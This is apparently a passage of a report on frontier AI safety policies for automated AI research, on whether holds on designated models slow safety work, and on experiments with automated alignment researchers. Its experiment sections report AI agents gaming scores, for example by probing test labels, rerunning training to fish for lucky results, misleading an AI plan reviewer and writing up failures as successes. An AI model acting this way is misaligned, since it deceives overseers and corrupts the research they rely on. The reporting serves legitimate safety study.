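If the halt stops only the successor, it resembles the hold with a safety exemption, which added a month and a half of margin in the earlier example. If it stops every training run, alignment researchers lose some of their most useful experiments. The halt may also be short. The framework has the same rule for Critical hacking ability, yet OpenAI released Astra on the same day that its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model had reached that level.

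| Threshold | What the model can do | Main duties | What may have to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2025, AI R&D-4 | Automate an entry-level researcher's work | ASL-3 security, affirmative case | Training of comparable models, until security is ready |
| Anthropic 2025, AI R&D-5 | Produce two years' progress in one | Security against states, probably an affirmative case | Not yet specified |
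| Anthropic 2026 | Replace the whole research staff, or double the rate of progress | Security projects, logging, alignment assessments, outside review | Development and deployment, in certain competitive situations |
| OpenAI High | Act as a mid-career engineer for every researcher | Security controls, misalignment report | Nothing |
| OpenAI Critical | Fully automate AI research | Safeguards during development | Further development, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

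### What happens when the developer is unsure

Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to show that a new model was well below the threshold or else act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic foresaw that it might spend "a substantial period" unable to rule the capability out, even with no sign that its models were close. A company that follows such a rule will make precautionary designations, and some of them will be wrong. However, a model needed no further check if it could not handle a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

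Version 3.4 has no equivalent rule for AI research, so Anthropic no longer has to treat its own uncertainty as a positive result. A model crosses the threshold if Anthropic determines that it has passed one of the two tests. The second test is still somewhat precautionary, since it requires only that automation plausibly explains the doubling. Dropping the rule makes over-designation less likely and a missed capability more likely.

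OpenAI's framework relies on judgment from the start. A group of senior staff reviews the test scores and all the other evidence, and can recommend a designation, decide against one or ask for more research. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

Anthropic relied on a survey of 16 employees when it decided in February 2026 not to designate Claude Opus 4.6. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent.

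Five of the 16 participants at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR called the miscount a significant issue in its original review.

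METR also objected that Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, and that one heading in the survey referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR's own experiments had made it doubt that people can judge how much AI affects their work. METR found no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had seen only summaries of its conversations with them.

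The answer options were a bigger problem. In the first example of the previous section, a developer should designate Heron if there is more than about a 17 percent chance that it is capable. Fifteen employees who each put the chance at 40 percent would have given Anthropic the same result as fifteen who put it at 1 percent. A survey like this could support a decision not to designate only if a false alarm were very harmful, as in the harsher example, where the threshold was 55 percent.

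METR also thought that Anthropic had asked too narrow a question, because progress could speed up enormously without full automation if AI systems ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction of research. The acceleration test in version 3.4 partly addresses this objection.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of evidence that emerged after Opus 4.6's release. METR had tested the model, and months of public use had produced no credible reports that it was automating a dangerous field of research. So Anthropic was probably right not to designate it. A stricter company might have designated it on the evidence available in February, and that would probably have been a false positive.

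Wrongly designating Opus 4.6 under the 2025 policy would have added little work for Anthropic. The policy would have required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and an affirmative case about the risks of misaligned goals. Anthropic was publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway. The policy would not have stopped its alignment researchers from using the model.

In April Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview was below the threshold, but held this view "with less confidence than for any prior model", according to a passage quoted in a forum thread that andsoitis started. Anthropic relied mainly on the experience of employees, who had used the model extensively and did not find it close to replacing research scientists, especially senior ones. A company can gather this kind of evidence only if its researchers can use the model, so a broad hold would keep it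 from gathering some of the best evidence for lifting the designation.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) again rated the risk from automated research "low". The ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found noticeably less conviction in this rating than before, because the models had become too capable for the best tests to measure. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review but had not, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, urged it to reconsider next time.

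In November, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR was more definite. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, she compares METR's separate measurement of acceleration with Anthropic's policy and concludes that the company appears to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic had METR remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

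This disagreement makes it harder to say what counts as a false positive. METR and Anthropic agreed about the danger and had access to much of the same data, but they could still differ over whether the models had crossed the threshold. Anthropic had revised the definition only a week before the date in question. If the threshold is open to interpretation, experts who agree on what a model can do may still disagree about whether its designation was a mistake.

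### Which duties could slow safety research

Stricter security would slow some safety researchers more than others. Those who prompt Heron through the company's ordinary software would barely notice stronger protection of its weights. Interpretability researchers need access to the model's internals, so they would probably lose time if the developer moved the weights to an isolated network or let fewer people use them. Security also requires staff. Anthropic expected the ASL-3 standard to occupy 5 to 10 percent of its employees, though a company that already meets the standard does not have to commit that many people again for each new designation.

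Writing the safety argument takes time from the people best able to do alignment research. If Heron is weaker than its developer feared, they will spend some of that time looking for dangers that a weak model could not pose. But they may also develop tests they can use on later models.

Rules about employees could affect some safety work more directly. Alignment researchers sometimes deliberately train a model to misbehave, or remove its safeguards to see what it would do. Under an internal usage policy designed to stop malicious insiders, they might need permission first. How much this slows their research would depend on how long approval takes.

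The broadest limits on internal use may come from other parts of the policies. OpenAI's condition on large-scale internal deployment is part of its High level for hacking. Anthropic has a separate threshold for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, where its recommendations include monitoring or restricting what models do inside the company. Anthropic's August report describes a review before internal deployment, isolated environments, and automated filters that can block a model's actions. These measures were in place even though Anthropic did not think its research was moving twice as fast. They would have remained if Anthropic had wrongly designated a model for research ability and later corrected the mistake.

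The companies can also do more or less than their policies require. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause even where its policy does not call for one. It amended the policy four times between April and July 2026, and two of the amendments changed the AI research threshold. OpenAI wants its safety recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", and may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. The policies don't show how many researchers lose access to a model in practice, or for how long.

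Anthropic's policy does not impose a general ban on research, so it has no exemption for safety work. But if the company's leaders put a hold on Heron anyway, no clause would entitle the alignment team to keep using the model.

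## Experiments on how much safety research AI can do

The alignment team's loss in a hold depends on how much of its work Heron could have done. In 2026, several groups studied this question, or a similar one, by giving AI agents a research problem and letting them work on it for days. The agents did very well on most problems where a computer could score every attempt, and poorly where a person had to judge the answer.

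### Learning from a weak teacher

If models become smarter than the people who train them, some of the feedback they get will be wrong. Developers will then want the models to learn what people meant instead of copying their mistakes. Researchers study this problem by putting a small model in the person's place. In weak-to-strong supervision, the weak model labels a set of training examples, a stronger model learns from those labels, and the researchers measure how far the student surpasses its teacher. They use a score called the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

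PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy).

The ceiling is the accuracy the student would reach if it learned from correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the ceiling is 80 percent. A student that reaches 65 percent has recovered a quarter of the gap, so its PGR is 0.25. PGR is 0 if the student is no better than its teacher and 1 if it reaches the ceiling.

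In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on raising this score. The task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies. The student had four billion parameters and the teacher half a billion, both tiny by current standards. Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents then worked for five more days, or 800 agent-hours in total, and reached 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

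The researchers gave the agents little help. Each agent had its own workspace, a forum for sharing findings with the others, and a server that returned a PGR score for every attempt. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), each agent also got a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Without these hints, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, though they still scored almost three times as high as the two people. The agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow.

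Some of the resulting methods are easy to follow. In one (score 0.78), the agent estimated how likely the teacher was to be wrong about each example and combined that with the student's own leaning before training. In another (score 0.75), the agent kept only the half of the examples whose labels best fitted the patterns inside the student. Wen and colleagues had expected that many of the directions that worked would fail. Checking the agents' solutions also took them far less time than coming up with their own would have, so checking would not have cancelled out the time saved, at least on this problem.

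However, the result can't be converted into a speed-up figure, because the two people stopped at 0.23 and nobody knows how long they would have needed to reach 0.97, or whether they would have reached it. They were also tuning existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones.

The agents' methods did not always work on other tasks or models, either. Their best method scored 0.94 on a set of mathematics problems but only 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human result. Their second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's real training systems, it improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They tested only one idea, and they suspect that their way of reading the model's preferences was too crude. But Anthropic also concluded that the agents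 tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

Some agents exploited the scoring. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to pick that answer. On the coding problems, agents ran the code to see if it worked. Others changed their prediction on one test example at a time and inferred the correct label from whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

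The researchers disqualified the entries they caught and used the chatbot replies for the main experiment because they were harder to game. But the agents could submit as many attempts as they liked, so part of the 0.97 may come from fitting the test. Anthropic also acknowledged choosing a problem that was "unusually well-suited to automation" because it had a single objective measure of success.

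### Ten faults in small models

Chen, Wen and Kirchner's follow-up in August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested how well Claude Opus 4.8 could reduce ten faults that developers already try to train out of their models. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, write a short paper describing its method before seeing any results, and submit its code to another copy of Opus 4.8 for approval. It would then train a small open model for about half an hour on one chip and receive a score.

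The score was the share of the gap between the model's original result and a perfect one that the agent closed. If a model started at 0.4 on a benchmark and reached 0.7, the agent had closed half the gap. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the researchers combined their scores with a geometric mean, which is lower when progress is uneven. With two benchmarks, an agent that closed 80 percent of the gap on one and 20 percent on the other would get 40 percent, rather than the 50 percent an ordinary average would give, and an agent that made no progress on one of them would get zero.

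For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the faults. They had up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average.

| Fault | What the model does wrong | Share of gap closed | Hours until agents passed the best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% | 0.0 |
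| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | 79% | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% | 14.5 |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | 60% | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information | 57% | No human ideas |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for advantage | 41% | 3.5 |
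| Hallucination | Makes claims its source does not support | 40% | No human ideas |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% | No human ideas |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 7.4 |

The comparison favoured the agents, which could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers wrote down an idea and never saw how it did. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both raised the score and left the model's general abilities intact, but a second attempt might well have fixed this. Chen and colleagues treat the result as evidence for a division of labour rather than as a direct comparison. People would choose the benchmarks, agents would search for promising methods, and people would refine what the agents find.

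The difference in price may matter more than the difference in score. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents running for the full 48 hours cost at most $960, not counting the chips they used for training. One researcher working eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour cost $1,200. The agents also didn't seem to need the researchers' ideas as a starting point, since they did about as well in 30 runs that began with a human idea as in 30 runs without one.

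The improvements held up better than those in April. The top method for each fault also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, although the largest had only 14 billion parameters. In a separate test, agents spent a week reducing all ten faults together in models of 32 and 72 billion parameters.

The researchers also audited the models' behaviour with Petri, an open-source tool. An AI auditor invents a scenario and talks with the model to try to provoke the fault. An AI judge then rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The treated models did better than the originals for almost every fault and length of conversation. Nobody had used these ratings to choose the methods, so they were a fair test of whether the improvements were real. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as both auditor and judge,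 so this was not an outside audit.

The treatment may have had side effects. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, but their check could miss a drop of around ten points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten faults, with drops of 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. An alignment team would have to find out whether these losses were real before using such a method on a product.

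Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent, and excluded them. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance, but eight had tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their plans. One planned to defend a copy of a benchmark's format as "a generic pressure pattern". Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, though later models might not.

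### Security and interpretability

Some security work gives agents an even better score to aim at. In formal verification, a programmer writes a mathematical proof that a program has some property, and a computer checks every step. The proof covers all the inputs it is about, not just the ones somebody thought to test. In October 2026, Anthropic described a project with a partner, Theorem, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found in them.

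People have rarely done this work because it takes so long. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. The new proofs are often narrower, so proofs for 123 libraries are not equivalent to 123 proofs like seL4's. For a library used with RISC-V chips, for example, Claude proved that certain test programs could not crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. But an agent's arguments can't make a proof checker accept a bad proof, so people mainly need to check that the property is the right one and that the proof describes the real program. The proofs also remain valid if the developer later withdraws the model.

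The evidence for interpretability is much more indirect. In April, one of the best methods, with a PGR of 0.93, relied on a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The agent used the probe to look for a pattern that tracked the truth, and trusted the teacher's labels more where the probe agreed with them. In August, agents working on jailbreaks edited the internal direction linked to refusing a request. In both studies the agents used interpretability to raise a score, and explaining how a model works was not part of their task.

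Researchers could also score some interpretability tasks. For example, they could use new text to test a description of what one internal component responds to. It is harder to score whether a set of such descriptions explains why a model deceives people, which is what a safety team would want to know. Success in the other two fields is therefore weak evidence of how much a hold would harm interpretability research.

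### Where agents fell short

A numerical score does not guarantee success. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method that improved on a strong existing one. Human researchers had recently published such a method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, but neither of the tested models had seen that paper. Each model got 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

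On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's improvement, or 15 percent after adjusting for slower training. It apparently did so by copying methods it already knew. Claude Fable 5 found nothing that helped. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until a run scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both models wrote up their results as though they had succeeded.

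Two newer models had probably seen the paper on the human method in training, but neither matched that method's score. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding the method, without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several bad results. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas, as well as having them, is still a bottleneck.

Epoch AI's task and human baseline were very different from those in the Anthropic studies, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. In Anthropic's August study, the agents mostly refined published techniques, and 98 percent of their attempts on sycophancy used versions of the same one. Epoch AI asked for a new technique. It also compared the models with a human idea already shown to work, whereas Anthropic compared its agents first with a week of tuning by two people and then with researchers' untested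 first ideas. Agents may therefore do better than a typical researcher does in a typical week, even if they can't match a successful paper.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used no score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, gave each to an agent based on Opus 4.8, and asked some of the papers' writers to review the results. Each agent had six days, including a one-day extension, and $3,000 for model use, plus chips for experiments. One question, from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was how the personas of language models are structured and how far people can control them, which is close to both alignment and interpretability. The other was how to detect when the data a model receives no longer resemble its training data.

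The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the human authors', but dropped them after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

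The agents also made poor use of good criticism. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, and the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have changed the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts to misrepresent results, unlike in the scored studies. If anything, the agents gave up their more exciting claims too readily.

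Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had done the work, and they had their own way of answering the question. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a companion essay, calls the findings tentative and acknowledges that the team's known position in the debate on self-improving AI could influence its research. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

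Later models have not obviously solved the problem. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on tasks from Epoch's own work.

### Help with work that has no score

Agents could still be useful for open-ended safety research, even though these papers were rejected. An alignment team would not normally leave Heron alone for six days and then publish whatever it produced. A researcher who noticed after five hours that the agent had settled too early could tell it to go back, and would still save the time it takes to repair machines and run hundreds of experiments. Reviewers also found a result in one of the rejected papers interesting. Training a model on harmful answers can make it misbehave in many other ways, but the agent found that training it only on the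 style of such answers did not.

Agents can also help with open-ended work by taking over well-defined problems. Wen and colleagues point out that every hour a researcher spends on these problems is an hour not spent on the vaguer, riskier ideas that most need human judgment. During a hold, some researchers would have to return to the well-defined problems, so open-ended work would slow down even if Heron had contributed nothing to it directly.

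People would still have to decide what to measure. Chen and colleagues note that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, rare or too minor in weaker models for anyone to have built one. Others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so testing each attempted fix would take far longer than the half-hour runs in their study. They fear that alignment will then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

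Anthropic hopes that progress on "crisp" problems, those with verifiable outcomes, will help with "fuzzier" ones. A general method of weak-to-strong supervision could train agents to judge research that has no simple score, such as whether a project is well planned. If that worked, Heron's contribution to a scored problem could eventually speed up the rest of safety research. The failed transfer to Sonnet 4 suggests that such a method is still some way off.

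### Whether an older model could do the work

A hold on Heron would usually leave the team with Heron's predecessor. Some evidence suggests the predecessor would be good enough for much of the work. Opus 4.6 produced the 0.97 two months after Anthropic had judged it to be below its AI research threshold. So Anthropic could still have run the April experiment if it had wrongly designated a later model and withdrawn that model from research.

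In August, Chen and colleagues also asked a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to align a stronger one, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data and closed 65 percent of the safety gap across the ten faults. The released version of Opus 4.8, after the full training, closed 72 percent. Sonnet 5's best solution used only about 2,400 examples.

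This striking result is weaker than it first appears, for three reasons. Sonnet 5 was trying to improve its result on a Petri audit, and the researchers also used a Petri audit to compare the two versions. The full training has to deal with many problems outside the ten faults. And Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker than its subject, Opus 4.8, scoring 156 against 158 on Epoch AI's index of general capability.

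The experiment also required access to the stronger model, Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 had been under a complete hold, Sonnet 5 could still have done all the reasoning, but it would have had no model to train.

The best evidence on how much the work would slow down comes from outside safety research. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot with a single engineering task, and a team that could fall back on a model newer than Opus 4.6 would presumably slow down less.

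The gap may also keep widening. METR judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. On such tasks, a team with enough chips for the experiments might make up some of the difference by running more copies of the older model for longer, provided that model can find a solution at all. At $4 or even $22 an hour, doubling the number of agents is cheap compared with hiring people.

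### From ability to delay

All of these experiments measure what agents can do on tasks that researchers chose, usually because they suited an experiment. The loss from a hold is the delay in finishing the necessary safety work without the model. To estimate that delay from the experiments, we would need to know how much of the necessary work resembles the tasks they used.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a share g of the team's time, when it uses the older model, goes on gradable work, and that Heron would make this part k times as fast and leave the rest unchanged. A hold of D months then delays the work by

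D × g × (1 − 1/k).

If the speed-up k is 1.8, as in METR's pilot, and all of the work is gradable, a three-month hold delays safety research by 1.3 months. The delay is about 20 days if half of the work is gradable and about ten if a quarter is. These figures use a speed-up from an engineering task and assume that people can continue the open-ended work at their usual pace during the hold.

The same formula applies to capability research. If Heron speeds up gradable work equally in both fields, the hold delays the field with more of it longer. Suppose half of safety research and three quarters of capability research are gradable. The hold then delays safety research by two thirds of a month and capability research by a full month, so the safety margin grows by a third of a month. Anthropic says that alignment research often involves fuzzier problems than capability research, which suggests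 that a smaller share of it is gradable. But nobody has measured either share, and a model could easily help more with one field's gradable work than with the other's.

Developers test research ability mostly with tasks that have checkable answers, so a wrongly designated model will probably resemble the weaker version of Heron, which is good at scored tasks but poor at choosing experiments. A safety team would then mostly lose speed on benchmark-driven training, debugging and proofs, which the previous model can probably already do fairly well. The loss would be larger if Heron were the first model able to do some important kind of scored work, as Claude may have been for proofs about ordinary software.

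A more direct test would give some alignment teams the newest model and others its predecessor, as METR did with its participants, and follow them for months as they worked on projects they had chosen themselves. The teams with the older model would in effect be working under a hold. The test would have to count the time spent checking the agents' work and record whether the results held up on larger models.

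## Surveys and company data on how much AI speeds up research

Nobody appears to have run such a test, so for now estimates of the two speed-ups, s for safety research and c for capability research, have to come from company data and from asking researchers how much AI helps them. Company data give a rough idea of c, but there is much less evidence about s.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

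The most detailed evidence on c comes from METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that the team saw scores for unreleased models but never tried the models.

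METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval covers errors in each model's score, but not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR varied its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, which METR said could be because Anthropic's earlier results were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The estimate also depends on recent internal models that the public has never seen. Mowshowitz notes that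 it was about 1.7 before they were added to the data.

Most of the team still concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They relied partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, including estimates of progress in training methods and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said these details could help other developers speed up. Outsiders can examine the benchmark trend, but they have to trust METR on much of the other evidence. Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup, in the private version of its August risk report, was just under a factor of two.

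The doubling is not all due to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it, but thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest of these factors. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current increase, but Anthropic's staff had no agreed view.

This matters because c compares research with and without AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, Anthropic would be working at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so c is 2/1.2, or about 1.7. The same correction turns METR's outer figures of 1.3 and 3 into about 1.2 and 2.1. These values may be slightly low, because AI was already helping somewhat during the earlier period. They may also go out of date quickly, since METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration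 over the next year (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

### No clear speed-up at Google DeepMind

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but its internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate. This suggests that c at Google DeepMind was then close to 1, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic.

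The gap between the companies may be real, since they have different models and use them differently. But they also measured progress with different indices. Estimates from Anthropic's data alone range from 1.1 to 2.9, so some of the gap could easily come from the method.

### What technical workers report

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. It asked how much AI had increased the speed and value of their work. To measure value, it asked, among other questions, how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's.

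The median answer was 3 for speed and ranged from 1.4 to 2 for value, depending on the wording. METR considers value closer to what matters for research progress. For example, a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard may save days compared with building it by hand, but if they would never have built it otherwise and the project hardly needs it, the research is not much further along.

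The sample was not representative. METR recruited people largely through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2 percent of those it emailed replied. Still, 1.4 to 2 can stand in for s until someone surveys safety researchers separately.

### Why self-reports and code counts run high

People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In an earlier METR study, from early 2025, participants overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. METR also looked closely at seven survey respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could see public results of the work for only two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

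Time savings measured task by task tend to overstate how much AI speeds up work overall, because people give AI the tasks it does well. METR (2026) estimated from transcripts that seven of its technical staff completed tasks with Claude Code 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have without it. Those figures exclude everything the staff did without the tool, so METR treats them as a soft upper limit on the true speedup.

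Counting code has a similar weakness. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2021 to 2024. The company's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because counting lines measures quantity and not quality. Researchers also have to choose experiments, wait for them and interpret them. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that an eightfold increase in code still implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with this conclusion, which assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

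Even an accurate figure for researchers' productivity would be too high to use as c. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a number of that size is consistent with only a doubling of progress.

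Cotra estimates that researchers' labour must be sped up roughly 10 times to double overall AI progress, but stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower. Models improve through better methods and more training compute. Because AI is mainly speeding up the methods, they would have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must be sped up by the square of 2 to 3, which is 4 to 9 times. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour.

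Others doubt that the gain in labour is so large. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which is about an earlier model, calls a fourfold gain very unlikely. Such a gain would mean that Anthropic would be just as happy if its technical staff had no AI but could each do four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking.

Controlled trials should be more reliable than surveys and company data, but they are becoming harder to run. METR (2026) found that more and more developers refused to join its newer trial because they did not want to work without AI. Those developers probably gain the most from AI, so the trial probably underestimated the speed-up. METR also had trouble measuring the time spent by developers who ran several agents at once.

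### The missing comparison between safety and capability teams

None of these sources gives separate speed-ups for safety teams and capability teams. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* had warned in March 2026 that existing data, mostly capability benchmarks, might not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. The METR survey grouped people by occupation, not by whether they worked on safety. METR's own staff, who study the dangers of AI, are the closest group in the survey to a safety team, and they reported the lowest gains in value of any subgroup. But METR tentatively suggests that they lowered their answers because they knew about its earlier findings.

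Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three things that companies should report, one of which is how they divide their computing power. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the proposal, gives Anthropic's published figures for one week in July. About 6 percent of the computing power for AI research and development went to safety research. For research and development done by AI, the share was about 12 percent. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because they leave out work that improves both safety and capabilities.

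The difference between 6 and 12 percent suggests that AI labour uses about twice the share of computing power in safety research that it does in the rest. That could mean that safety teams depend heavily on agents, or only that they do fewer large training runs. The percentages do not show how much faster safety teams work. METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion.

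Anthropic may already have the data for a better comparison. It collected about 15,000 model development tasks from its internal records and had Claude sort them into 378 categories and rate how much of each kind of work AI did. By August, Claude led about 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. If the sample includes enough safety tasks, Anthropic could publish separate figures for safety and capability work. These would measure AI's share of the work rather than how fast the work goes, but a large difference between safety and capability work would still be informative.

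This is the most important missing number for judging a blanket hold, because a hold increases the safety margin only if c is greater than s. A more precise value of c cannot settle whether it is. If c is 1.7, for example, it is greater than s at the survey's lowest median but not at its highest.

### Reasons to expect a difference

Safety research may gain more from AI than capability research does, because it depends less on large training runs. According to IT之家, Anthropic says that safety research usually needs far less computing power than training a frontier model. A capability researcher whose agent sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a large training run. In the August study of ten faults in small models, by contrast, each attempt took about half an hour of training on one chip. One Anthropic researcher told METR that staff had left some ideas untested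 when coding each one took a day or two, and that with AI's help they now test many more. That benefit should be greatest where experiments need little computing power.

In Cotra's simple model, AI that makes labour four times as productive doubles the speed of research if labour and computing power have equal weight. If labour has three quarters of the weight, research goes about 2.8 times as fast. Nobody has measured these weights for safety research, so the second figure is only an illustration.

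But safety results are often harder to check. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability had accelerated since reasoning models arrived in 2024, but warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a similar pattern inside AI companies. Agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but they were significantly weaker at strategic judgment and at modelling adversaries. Safety researchers need both skills, for example when they design a monitor and must anticipate how a model might evade it.

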